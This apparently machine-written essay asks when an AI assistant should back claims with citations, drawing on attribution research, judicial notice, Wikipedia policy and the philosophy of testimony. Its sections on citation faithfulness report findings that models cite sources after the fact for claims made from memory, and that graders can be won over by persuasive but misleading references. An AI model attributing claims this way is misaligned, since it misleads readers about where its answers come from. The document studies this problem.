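# When an AI Assistant Should Assert a Claim and When It Should Back It with Evidence

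## What it means to assert a claim or to back it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It uses a language model, a neural network that generates text one word or word-piece at a time. Most answers contain several claims, which are statements that can be true or false. A bare assertion is a claim with no evidence attached. A backed claim comes with evidence that the reader could check, usually a citation in the form of a link or numbered marker that leads to a web page or document. Human writers also choose between the two, as when a journalist gives a source for the number of casualties in a battle but not for the day of the week the battle began.

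Claims differ in several respects at once, which makes the choice harder than it looks. Five examples give an idea of the range:

- Water freezes at 0 °C at normal pressure.
- 1 January 2000 was a Saturday.
- The maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is a certain number of grams.
- A certain person is the current head of a government agency.
- Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing.

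Nearly every adult reader knows the freezing point of water. Few know offhand what weekday a given date falls on, but they can check any calendar. A medicine's package leaflet gives the correct dose, but a reader who acts on a wrong figure can come to harm. A government agency may have appointed a new head since the model's training ended. People dispute the effects of rent control, so a single study can back a claim about them without resolving the dispute.

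### Where a claim comes from and how it gets a citation

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can produce from these numbers alone, such as the freezing point of water. The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and adds their text to the user's question before the model answers. If the agency's head was appointed after training ended, retrieval is the only dependable way for the model to give the right name.

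A model given retrieved passages still draws on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, gave four models ten retrieved passages per question and had annotators trace each statement in 1,200 answers to its source. The annotators attributed 87.0% of the statements to the passages, 9.3% to reasoning over earlier statements in the same answer, 3.1% to parametric knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. In one example of parametric knowledge, an answer gave the molecular formula of phenol, though the passages mentioned only its molar mass.

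An AI assistant can get the sources it cites before, during or after writing an answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers and identifies 126 approaches that draw on outside documents. In 58% of these, the system retrieves documents first and the model uses them to write its answer. In 18%, the model writes first and the system then searches for a source to fit each claim. In 20%, the user supplies the documents, and in the remaining 4%, the model triggers a search partway through the answer. In Google's documented format for its Gemini models, each citation links a stretch of the answer, marked by start and end positions, to one or more web pages.

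A model can also write a citation from memory, without retrieving anything, and may then cite a source that does not exist. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, found that this was rare in the best models. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.2% of citations were to a law or section that does not exist. Weaker models invented citations far more often. Across all 33 models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that does not exist. For the best models, problems with citations to real documents are therefore more pressing.

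### Four questions about one claim

When people call a citation "good", they tend to confuse four questions: whether the claim is true, whether the source supports it (that is, says what the claim says), whether the claim came from the source, and whether it needed a source at all.

A claim can be true without support, or supported but false. The statement that water freezes at 0 °C is true even if no source is given. A three-year-old staff page can fully support a claim about who currently heads an agency, but the claim is false if that person has since left. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested GopherCite, their system that answers questions and quotes a source. On TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions, human raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quote, but only 22.2%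 truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format is partly at fault, because a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer if no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow.

A genuine, relevant source can also fail to support a claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) built new research questions from published papers and checked how much of each question the models said existing papers had answered. Even when a question differed from its original paper in several core parts, the models called that paper a near match 48% of the time.

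A claim's provenance, meaning where it came from, is harder to see. Suppose a model produces the painkiller dose from memory and then attaches a leaflet that happens to agree. The claim is true and the leaflet supports it, but the model didn't use the leaflet to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization, and calls a citation faithful only if the model actually relied on the document. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

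Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with an added control on models of 7 billion parameters. One model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Roughly one in seven citations moved this way on Wikipedia-based questions, compared with 2.9% on web text. Training that rewarded correct answers did not lower the rate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a likely mechanism in another small model. The citation marker depends heavily on whether a name in the question also appears in the document, and the process that produces the marker can run in parallel to the one that produces the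 answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) isolated memory more directly in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have drawn on memory. In six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the method could test came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. The share of claims from memory depends on how far off the false date is. For one model, it ranged from 4.6% when the date was wrong by a few years to 16.3% when it was wrong by more than a century. These results are better evidence that models attach citations to claims from memory than of how often commercial assistants do so.

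A reader who opens the leaflet and finds the dose there has good evidence for it, however the model produced the figure. Whether the figure came from the leaflet matters more to a reader who doesn't open it and takes the citation as a sign that the model used it. It probably matters most for a claim like the one on rent control. If the model answers from memory and then adds a citation, the source was chosen because it agrees with the answer, and in a live dispute some source will agree with either side.

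Whether a claim needs a source is a separate question, and the answer depends on the claim's content, its readers and the stakes. Citing a physics textbook for the freezing point of water can be pointless, even if the model consulted the book and it supports the claim. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, observe that researchers have mostly asked which document to attach to a given text, and seldom which text should have one. A claim may also need a source when the model has retrieved none that supports it. Xu and colleagues leave statements like the phenol formula out of their scoring because no retrieved passage contains them. That is fair for grading citations, but a student who copies the formula may want a source for it.

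### What each choice costs

A wrong bare assertion misleads the reader and gives them nothing to check it against. A wrong dose can injure someone, though a wrong weekday for 1 January 2000 would probably do little harm. Even when a bare assertion is correct, a reader who doubts it has to do the search that the assistant skipped.

Backing a claim costs money. Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, when it opened web search to developers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research*. Google bills developers for each query that a Gemini 3 model issues, so a single question about a football final can incur two charges. A cent is a trivial price for getting a dose right, but searching for the freezing point of water across millions of answers costs a lot for very little benefit.

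Citations also take up space and attention. Ando and Harada argue that too few of them weaken users' trust and their ability to verify claims, while too many lower satisfaction, efficiency and the accuracy of decisions. But their evidence that too many citations do harm is indirect, because the two works they cite for it date from 2004 and 2010, long before assistants of this kind existed.

### Assistants that learned to show evidence

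Early systems showed evidence largely to help people grade their answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links and quoted passages, then wrote an answer that cited its quotes. Contractors compared pairs of answers, and the quotes let them judge accuracy without doing their own research. They preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Under their instructions, a claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, which was an early rule on when a claim needs a citation. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, so users may rely on them too much, and that the training rewards references that graders find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence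 as a whole.

GopherCite, which DeepMind presented in March 2022, narrowed the evidence to a verbatim quote. The model generated the claim and then the quote, which Menick and colleagues write as a product of probabilities:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

In words, given the question and the retrieved documents, the probability of an answer with its quote equals the probability of the answer times the probability of the quote given that answer. Raters judged the answers plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. The system could also reply "I don't know" when a learned quality score was too low. When it declined roughly the third of questions with the lowest scores, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues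 acknowledged that the method does not guarantee that the quote is the reason for the claim, and that some true claims, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", have no short quote to back them.

WebGPT and GopherCite looked for evidence for every question, but DeepMind's Sparrow, which followed in September 2022, could reply without it. To train Sparrow to choose, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) showed raters four candidate replies to the same message, two with evidence from a Google search and two without, and asked them to pick the best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which reply people will prefer. It learned to give low scores to unnecessary evidence as well as to poor evidence. In use, Sparrow drafted eight replies, four with search results and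 four without, and showed the user the one with the best combined score for rater preference and compliance with a set of conduct rules. This ranking determined whether the reply included evidence, so nobody had to specify which questions need it.

Sparrow's choice of whether to show evidence matched the raters' own view in over 90% of 631 cases. When it did show evidence for a factual question, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. The 90% figure needs some care because the test included 100 conversational questions. Glaese and colleagues illustrate the choice with "How are you?" and "What is the radius of Earth?". Telling small talk from facts is much easier than telling a fact that can simply be asserted, such as the freezing point of water, from one that needs evidence, such as the dose of a painkiller. Sparrow also chose once per reply, so it never had to decide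 which claims within a reply needed evidence. The raters' judgments were not firm either. In 7% of cases they had asked for evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of those they changed their minds after reading the reply.

Search with citations is now standard in the main products. InfoQ (2025) listed live search in Claude, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity, and Ando and Harada count the GPT series, Gemini and Qwen among the systems that present citations. The decision to search has also moved into the model. Google explained that an earlier version of Gemini's search tool scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how much a search would help, and developers set the threshold for searching to manage delay and cost. In the newer workflow that Google describes, the model decides whether a search would improve the answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, citations are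 always on when Claude searches the web. Much of the decision to cite therefore depends on the decision to search, and an answer from memory alone will usually have no citations.

### Four views on when a claim needs evidence

Courts and encyclopedias require proof only for claims that people can reasonably dispute, and courts accept certain other facts without proof, a practice called judicial notice. Many philosophers of testimony hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, a right called default trust. Much of the research on attribution sets a stricter standard, requiring a source for every claim that a reader could check. Work on model uncertainty suggests a sliding scale, on which an assistant should back a claim when the expected harm from an error outweighs the effort of providing evidence.

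## Evidence only for what can reasonably be disputed: courts and encyclopedias

In court, a party who relies on a fact normally has to prove it, even if it seems obvious to everyone. This is slow and expensive, and the best argument for it is that people are poor judges of what is obvious. *Ross v. United States* (2025), from the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, is a good example. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car on a day that reached 98 °F (37 °C) and came back about an hour and twenty minutes later, after firefighters had let the dog out. The trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, remarking that nobody needs an expert to conclude that leaving a dog in the car like this fails to protect it from the weather.

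The appeal court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The prosecution had not shown how hot the car became or that the dog had suffered, and it argued that common knowledge could replace the missing evidence. The majority pointed out that common knowledge could easily be wrong here. The car's windows were open a few inches, and it appeared to be in the shade. According to a Department of Energy website, the air under trees can be up to 25 °F (14 °C) cooler than the air over nearby blacktop. The prosecution assumed that thick fur traps heat, but the American Kennel Club explains that a double coat can keep a dog cool. The majority also cited an earlier case in which it had refused to assume that a working ten-year-old car was worth at least $1,000, because nobody had given evidence of its mileage or maintenance.

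Judge Deahl, who dissented, thought this was absurd, because nobody has ever opened a parked car on a hot day and felt a gust of cool air, and the video showed very little shade. He also noted that the cruelty statute requires the victim to be an animal, yet the prosecution offered no evidence that a dog is one, and nobody minded. So even a court that insists on proof has to accept some facts without it, and the judges in *Ross* disagreed about which ones.

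### Two ways around proof

US federal courts apply the exception through Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2025) reprints the current rule. A judge may take judicial notice of a fact, accepting it without evidence, if it is not subject to reasonable dispute. The fact must either be generally known in the area the court serves or be accurately and readily established from sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

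A court would accept the freezing point of water as general knowledge. It would also accept the weekday of 1 January 2000, because anyone can check it on a calendar. In *Ross*, the trial judge took notice of a National Weather Service printout of the day's temperature, so the prosecution didn't need a meteorologist to prove that it was hot outside.

A judge can notice a fact that everyone knows without a document, but a fact such as the weekday of a particular date requires a source, such as a calendar. A judge may notice either kind unprompted, and must do so if a party asks and supplies the necessary information. For the second kind, the rule in effect lets a party rely on one very good source without calling a witness to vouch for it. The closest equivalent in an AI assistant's answer is a claim with a single link to an official page. Judicial notice therefore supports bare assertions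 mainly for generally known facts, which are far fewer than the facts that can be looked up.

Rule 201 also gives each party a right to be heard on whether notice is proper and on what fact the judge is noticing. A party who learns of the notice only afterwards can still ask for a hearing. This matters because judges often take notice of a fact without realizing it, according to the drafting committee's notes to the federal *Rules of Evidence*. Similarly, the Court of Appeal for Ontario recognized in *R. v. J.M.* (2021) that judicial notice has a procedural side, which governs what a judge must do before relying on a fact that neither party raised (O'Connell, *Judicial Notice*, 2021).

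The effect of judicial notice depends on the kind of trial. In a civil case, the judge must tell the jury to accept the fact as conclusive. In a criminal case, the judge must tell the jury that it may or may not do so, even though the fact is beyond reasonable dispute. An early draft of the rule made this distinction, but a later draft dropped it on the theory that the right to a jury trial does not extend to matters beyond reasonable dispute. The House Judiciary Committee restored it because it thought that ordering a criminal jury to accept any fact was contrary to the spirit of the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial.

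### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, the facts of the particular case (who did what, where, when, how and why). It leaves out legislative facts, the general facts judges use to decide what the law is or should be. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, introduced the distinction in 1942.

The notes to the *Rules of Evidence* illustrate legislative facts with *Hawkins v. United States* (1958). The Supreme Court kept an old rule that one spouse could not testify against the other, reasoning that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. People can dispute that claim. Davis argued that judge-made law would stop growing if judges could consider only indisputable facts, because the facts they most need for hard questions are usually open to dispute. The drafters agreed and set no standard of proof for legislative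 facts.

*Judicial Notice in the Proposed Federal Rules of Evidence* (1969), a law review note, criticized the rule for having no test to distinguish legislative facts from facts about the particular case. Its example is whether school segregation harms Black children psychologically, which is both a fact about particular pupils and a reason for changing the law. The note suggested that a party who wants a court to notice a legislative fact should at least show that well-informed people could reasonably believe it.

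A third group of facts is so basic that no rule governs it. When a witness to an accident mentions a "car", everyone in the courtroom assumes, for example, that it has an engine and probably four wheels with rubber tires. Davis thought every case involves hundreds or thousands of facts like these. But courts sometimes require proof of them. In 1932 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to take judicial notice that 7956 South Chicago Avenue was in Chicago, so the prosecution had failed to show that the crime took place in Cook County. In a later case, the same court accepted a similar address because people commonly leave the city out of local addresses.

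The claim that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing is a legislative fact, so a judge ruling on the validity of a rent law could read the research and form a view without anyone formally proving it. An AI assistant should still cite a source for the claim. The judge has to decide the case and can't wait for economists to agree, and the losing side can attack the judge's view on appeal. An assistant doesn't have to settle the question, so it can say that the effect is disputed and cite research on both sides.

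### Whether anyone may contradict a noticed fact

For decades, scholars of evidence disagreed about what happens after a judge takes judicial notice of a fact. Edmund Morgan held that notice should cover only indisputable facts and should therefore be final. Flanz, in the *Alberta Law Review*, quotes Morgan as saying that a court must stop a party from "inducing a false result" by contesting what is demonstrably beyond dispute among reasonable people. On this view, letting a lawyer bring evidence that 1 January 2000, a Saturday, was a Sunday could only waste time or mislead the jury.

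James Bradley Thayer and John Henry Wigmore saw judicial notice as a convenience. In their view, a judge could also notice facts that were merely unlikely to be challenged, and an opponent could still bring evidence against them. A Canadian text, *Judicial Notice*, quotes Thayer as saying that to notice a fact is often merely to presume it, "assuming it until there shall be reason to think otherwise".

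Morgan's notice is narrow and final, while Thayer's is broad and provisional. Each position is consistent, but a court that mixed the two could make a doubtful fact final. The 1969 note warned that if a judge wrongly notices a fact that is open to dispute, the jury instruction makes it indisputable, and the other side cannot put its evidence before the jury. The note argued for the broad and provisional version, saying it would save just as much time because parties would seldom challenge a noticed fact.

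The drafters of Rule 201 sided with Morgan, and so did Canada's Supreme Court. One of the drafters' reasons was that letting a party dispute a noticed fact before the jury would be unfair, because that party would need admissible evidence when its opponent had needed none. The debate continues over criminal trials. *Rethinking the Conclusiveness of Judicial Notice* (Gjoka, 2009) argues that the defense should be able to rebut notice that works against the accused.

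Thayer's version is much closer to how a conversation with an AI assistant works. Nothing the assistant states is final, and a reader who doubts a claim can ask for a source or look one up. This supports stating claims without evidence fairly freely, as long as the reader has some reason to doubt the false ones. But a reader who is told the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller may have no reason to doubt it.

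### A stricter test near the deciding issue

Canadian judges have most explicitly applied another idea, that the standard for accepting a fact without proof should depend on how important the fact is to the case. The basic test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Find* (2001). The accused, charged with 21 counts of sexual assault on children, wanted to question potential jurors about bias. The defense first had to show a realistic potential that some jurors could not set their prejudices aside. One way to do this was through judicial notice, in which a court accepts a fact without proof. The court said the threshold for judicial notice was strict because nobody swears to a noticed fact or tests it by cross-examination. The fact must either be so generally accepted that reasonable people do not debate it, or be something that can be immediately and accurately demonstrated from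 readily accessible sources of "indisputable accuracy". The court dismissed the appeal.

Four years later, in *R. v. Spence* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a Black man convicted of robbing an East Indian pizza delivery person. The trial judge had let the defense ask potential jurors whether they were biased against Black people, but not whether the victim's race would affect them. On appeal, an intervener asked the court to take notice that jurors may feel a "natural sympathy" for a victim of their own race. The court was willing to take notice of racial prejudice against visible minorities, which it called notorious and indisputable. It refused to do the same for natural sympathy because some jurors might feel it and others might not, no authoritative work settled the question, and accepting it would have decided the appeal.

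According to the summary in Lerners' *Of Note*, the closer a fact comes to deciding the case, the more pressing it is for the fact to meet the strict test. For facts further from the deciding issue, *Spence* requires only that reasonable people who have informed themselves would accept the fact as beyond reasonable dispute for the purpose at hand. A court may therefore accept a fact without evidence as background but require evidence for the same fact when the verdict depends on it.

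Davis had proposed something similar in 1955, arguing that judges should weigh how close the fact is to the center of the controversy, how certain it is, and whether it is adjudicative or legislative. The 1969 note also argued that courts should be able to take judicial notice of slightly disputable facts when those facts are not crucial. The text of Rule 201 contains no such sliding scale.

The outcome of a case can depend on a small fact. Pender Litigation's *Improper Application of Judicial Notice Leads to New Trial* describes a trial in which the police found the accused's fingerprint and an unidentified print on a garbage bag at the scene. The judge took judicial notice that garbage bags come on a roll and that people have to remove their gloves to detach one, which explained how the prints got there. Nobody would ask for a source for this in a conversation about kitchen supplies, but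 here it helped to convict someone, and the appeal court set the convictions aside and ordered a new trial.

The most useful lesson an assistant's designers could take from the law of evidence is that the need for evidence depends on how a claim will be used, as well as on its content. Suppose one user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller to settle a quiz question, and another asks because a feverish relative has already taken several tablets. The same claim answers both users and is equally likely to be true, but the second user is about to act on it. A Canadian judge would therefore require more support for it in the second case, while a rule based only on content would treat both cases alike.

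### Web pages and chatbots in court

Judges can now look up almost anything in seconds, which has made "readily determined" easy to satisfy. The dispute is now over whether a given web page is a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. The answer depends less on the medium than on who published the fact and why. In *O'Toole v. Northrop Grumman* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a trial judge should have accepted without proof a retirement fund's past earnings, which the company itself had published online. In *Victaulic v. Tieman* (2007), another appeals court faulted a judge for taking facts about a company's business from what appeared to be its website, since such sites are marketing and full of puffery. In *Badasa v. Mukasey* (2008), an appeals court sent an asylum case back for reconsideration after an immigration judge had relied partly on Wikipedia for the meaning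 of a travel document.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Krymowski* (2005), demonstrators had carried signs attacking "Gypsies", but the charge named "Roma" as their target. The trial judge acquitted them because the prosecution had not proved that the two words could refer to the same people. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have taken judicial notice of the dictionary definitions, which means accepting them without formal proof, and that they would have shown the connection.

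The majority in *Ross* cited web pages on shade, dog fur and barking, but expressly declined to say whether they were accurate, since a proper trial might have debunked them. It used them only to raise doubts about what everyone supposedly knew. An AI assistant could likewise cite a single study as a reason to doubt a common belief about rent control without treating the study as proof of the opposite.

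*Ross* also contains that court's first published discussion of AI tools in judicial decisions. Judge Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car in those conditions, and it answered with an unequivocal yes. Three law clerks who asked the same question got similar answers. ChatGPT's answer about an older case, in which a German shepherd was left outside in the cold for five hours, amounted to "it depends", which matched the court's decision to reverse that conviction. The majority replied by asking ChatGPT about the used car from the earlier case. ChatGPT valued it at $3,000 to $5,000, although the court had refused to assume that it was worth even $1,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt and got a more cautious answer.

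Both sides nevertheless doubted that ChatGPT shows what is common knowledge. Deahl's reason was that the program, when asked for the forty-first element in the periodic table, correctly answered niobium, which hardly anyone knows. Any assistant that tries to apply the general-knowledge test by consulting itself faces the same serious problem. A language model has absorbed far more than any reader, so the ease with which it produces a fact is poor evidence that the reader knows it too. The answer would still qualify by the other route, because anyone can check a periodic table.

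Other judges have been open to some uses of chatbots and opposed to others. Techdirt's *Judge Experiments With ChatGPT, And It's Not As Crazy As It Sounds* (2024) reported that Judge Newsom of a federal appeals court suggested in 2024 that judges consider consulting language models about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. The same year, a federal court in New York rejected ChatGPT as a cross-check on lawyers' fees. Greenberg Traurig's *Court Rejects Use of ChatGPT-4 as a Cross-Check* notes that the lawyers had not explained what they typed into it. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that a judge caught a lawyer using a chatbot to help answer questions at a hearing and has barred the practice in her court. None of these judges treated a chatbot as a source whose accuracy is beyond question.

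Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert, such as an AI model's analysis, would have to meet the same reliability requirements as for expert testimony (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). The proposal exempts the output of "basic scientific instruments", so a thermometer reading would be easy to admit. The committee in charge sent the proposal back for revision and further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

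Courts have also begun to decide who is liable for an AI system's false claims, and linking to sources may not protect the company that runs it. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reported that, in a case over false statements in its AI-written search summaries, Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court rejected these arguments. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, it also noted that the cited sources did not support the statements, and Google plans to appeal. In Georgia, a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been accused of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that the court dismissed the claim in light of OpenAI's warnings about inaccuracy and the user's admission that he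 had not believed the output.

### Wikipedia and academic writing

Wikipedia's editors, like an AI assistant, must decide which claims to back with evidence, and their policy on verifiability resembles judicial notice. A reliable published source must exist for everything in an article, but editors have to cite it in the text only for quotations, contentious claims about living people, and material "challenged or likely to be challenged". If an editor objects to an unsourced claim, whoever wants to keep it must find a source. "Paris is the capital of France" needs no citation, since sources obviously exist and nobody is likely to object.

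Wikipedia's editors have to predict which claims are "likely to be challenged," and their predictions differ. Two essays on the site, neither of them official policy, take opposing sides. *You don't need to cite that the sky is blue* argues that demanding sources for things every reader knows, such as the usual number of fingers on a hand, wastes effort and clutters the text. *You do need to cite that the sky is blue* replies that what seems obvious to one person may not be obvious to another, and that a source for a truly well-known fact should be easy to find. Looking for a source may also lead the writer to a more accurate sentence, since the sky is often gray, and red at sunset.

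The second essay rightly points out that writers tend to overestimate what their readers know. It is less convincing about the burden of citations. Finding one source for the claim that the sky is blue takes a minute, but an article with a footnote on every word that someone might not know would be very hard to read. Wikipedia's policy works fairly well because a writer's first guess about what needs a source doesn't have to be right. Anyone can add a "citation needed" tag to a sentence, and many people have. Researchers have since trained models on those tags.

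Universities similarly tell students that they need not cite common knowledge. MIT's handbook on academic integrity defines this as information that the average educated reader would accept as reliable without looking it up, such as the temperature at which water freezes. The handbook also counts knowledge shared within a field, so a physicist writing for physicists need not cite a basic law of crystallography. It warns that what is common knowledge in one culture or discipline may not be in another. Writing guides add rules of thumb, such as Purdue University's advice to look for at least five credible sources that give the fact without citing anyone.

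Academic citation also serves to credit the person whose idea it was, which citation in courts and encyclopedias mostly does not. A student who takes an original argument from a book must cite the book even if every reader would accept the argument immediately. When an assistant answers an ordinary factual question, credit is usually secondary, but it matters if the answer repeats one researcher's theory of rent control. The academic rule's focus on a particular reader is the part that applies best to assistants.

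### Sorting the five claims

These tests give the same result in the easy cases. The table applies them to the five claims from the start, assuming the outcome of the court's case does not depend on the weekday or the freezing point.

| Claim | Judicial notice | Wikipedia | Academic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes at 0 °C at normal pressure | Yes, as general knowledge | No citation unless someone objects | Common knowledge |
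| 1 January 2000 was a Saturday | Yes, from a calendar | Probably no citation | Usually no citation |
| The maximum daily dose of a painkiller | Perhaps, from official labeling, but proof if the case turns on it | Citation, preferably to a strong medical source | Citation, except perhaps among specialists |
| The current head of a government agency | Yes, from an official and current source | Citation, because the fact changes | Citation with a date |
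| Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing | No, as an adjudicative fact | Citation, with the disagreement described | Citation |

An official source can settle both the dose and the agency head, so nobody could reasonably dispute either for long. If "not reasonably disputable" were the whole test for a bare assertion, an assistant could state both without a source. Courts avoid that result because the judge sees the source before taking judicial notice. When a good source would settle a claim, an assistant should probably link to it, at least if an error would matter or the fact may have changed since the model's training. Most readers would not want a link for the weekday.

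### What a conversation with an assistant lacks

When one side asks a judge to notice a fact, the other side's lawyer has every reason to object if the fact is wrong, and Rule 201 guarantees a hearing. On Wikipedia, other editors can challenge a claim, and they may know the subject better than its author does. An assistant usually has one reader, who asked the question because they did not know the answer. "Likely to be challenged" is a poor guide for an assistant, because such a reader will not challenge a false claim that sounds right and may challenge a true one that sounds odd.

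A court also has a judge, separate from the parties, who decides whether a claim needs proof, whereas an assistant decides this about its own claims. In *Ross*, that would be like letting the prosecution decide what everyone knows about dogs in hot cars. Designers can partly separate the two roles, for example by having a second model check which claims lack evidence, but a second model trained on much the same text may overlook the same claims.

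Courts and encyclopedias also keep records that let others find and correct mistakes. When a judge takes notice of a fact, a higher court can review the ruling, which is how the accused in the garbage bag case got a new trial. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article. A claim an assistant makes without evidence in a private conversation may never reach anyone who can correct it, and the next user may get the same error.

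Whether a fact is generally known also depends on the audience. Rule 201 ties the test to the area a court serves, so a judge can take judicial notice of a local street name that people elsewhere wouldn't know. An AI assistant answers people in every country, of every age and profession. Judge Deahl, who was certain that everyone knows how hot a parked car gets, mentioned growing up in Arizona. A reader in Reykjavik may never have felt that heat. The assistant can sometimes tell from the conversation that it is talking to a child, or to a pharmacist, who needs no source for a routine dose. When it can't tell, it has to guess what the reader knows, and leaving out a source the reader needed does more harm than adding an unnecessary one.

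Proof also takes longer in a trial than in an AI assistant's answer. Judicial notice is justified partly because calling a witness to establish the date would waste hours of everybody's time. A web search is quick, so saving time is a weaker reason to leave evidence out of an answer than out of a trial.

But the largest difference is that a language model may misstate a fact that no reasonable person would dispute. Judicial notice assumes that the court gets such a fact right once it looks. A judge who wants to know what day of the week 1 January 2000 fell on can check a calendar, but a model answering from memory may write "Sunday" when it was a Saturday. Because the correct day is beyond reasonable dispute, every test in this section would allow the model to give its wrong answer without evidence.

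## Trust unless there is reason to doubt: the philosophy of testimony

A judge who takes notice of a fact accepts it without hearing a witness, but outside court people usually accept a fact because someone told them. Philosophers call this testimony, a word they use whenever one person tells another something, even where the sugar is. Most of what anyone knows about history, geography or medicine comes from testimony, as does everyone's knowledge of their own date of birth.

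Philosophers of testimony mainly disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. They have written less about which claims the speaker should back with evidence, but the two questions are connected. Speakers can assert most claims without evidence if hearers may simply believe what they hear, but will often have to provide reasons if hearers need them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two cases. In the first, a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you are clearly justified in believing it. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing. You have no reason to doubt the stranger, but you also have no evidence that this person usually tells the truth.

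Non-reductionists think that you may believe the stranger, because hearers have a right to believe what a speaker says unless they have a defeater, which is a reason to think that the claim is false or the speaker unreliable. A further reason can cancel a defeater. In an example from *Looking beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism* (Bräuer 2018), someone at your table says that it is 4:30, but your watch shows 3:30. That gives you a reason to doubt them until you remember that the clocks have changed and you haven't reset your watch.

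Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to believe that testimony is reliable, as well as having no reason to doubt it. Those positive reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The view is called reductionism because it holds that trust in other people reduces to perception, memory and inference.

### Why a hearer might simply believe

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that people naturally tend to believe what they hear and to tell the truth. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he reasoned that if trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but it is strongest in childhood and experience limits it. On this view, trusting a speaker is as basic as trusting one's eyes. Alvin Plantinga, a recent defender of the view, imagines a five-year-old whose father says that Australia is a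 large country that takes up a whole continent. The child believes him without reasoning that his earlier statements mostly proved true, and couldn't have reasoned that way about the first things anyone told them.

Reid may well be right about how children form beliefs, but that doesn't show the beliefs are justified. James Van Cleve, a reductionist, accepts that small children believe nearly everything they are told, but argues that their beliefs are justified only in a practical sense, because believing their parents is useful even without good evidence for what they say.

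Tyler Burge's argument for trusting testimony doesn't depend on human nature. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept anything that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. People don't need to be able to explain this entitlement to have it, so it covers children. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that reason tends toward truth, so on the face of it the statement comes from a source of truth. In his words, "Intelligible affirmation is the face of reason; reason is a guide to truth." But a rational speaker can be badly informed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument would work equally well in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and hearers there presumably shouldn't trust them.

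C. A. J. Coady argued that testimony has to be mostly true for anyone to understand it. An explorer among Martians, for example, could learn their word for rain only if they usually said it when it was raining. Peter Graham replied by imagining honest people who understand one another perfectly, even though their perception or memory is so poor that most of what they believe and say about anything beyond their immediate surroundings is false. Graham is a non-reductionist himself, so he was disputing Coady's argument, not its conclusion.

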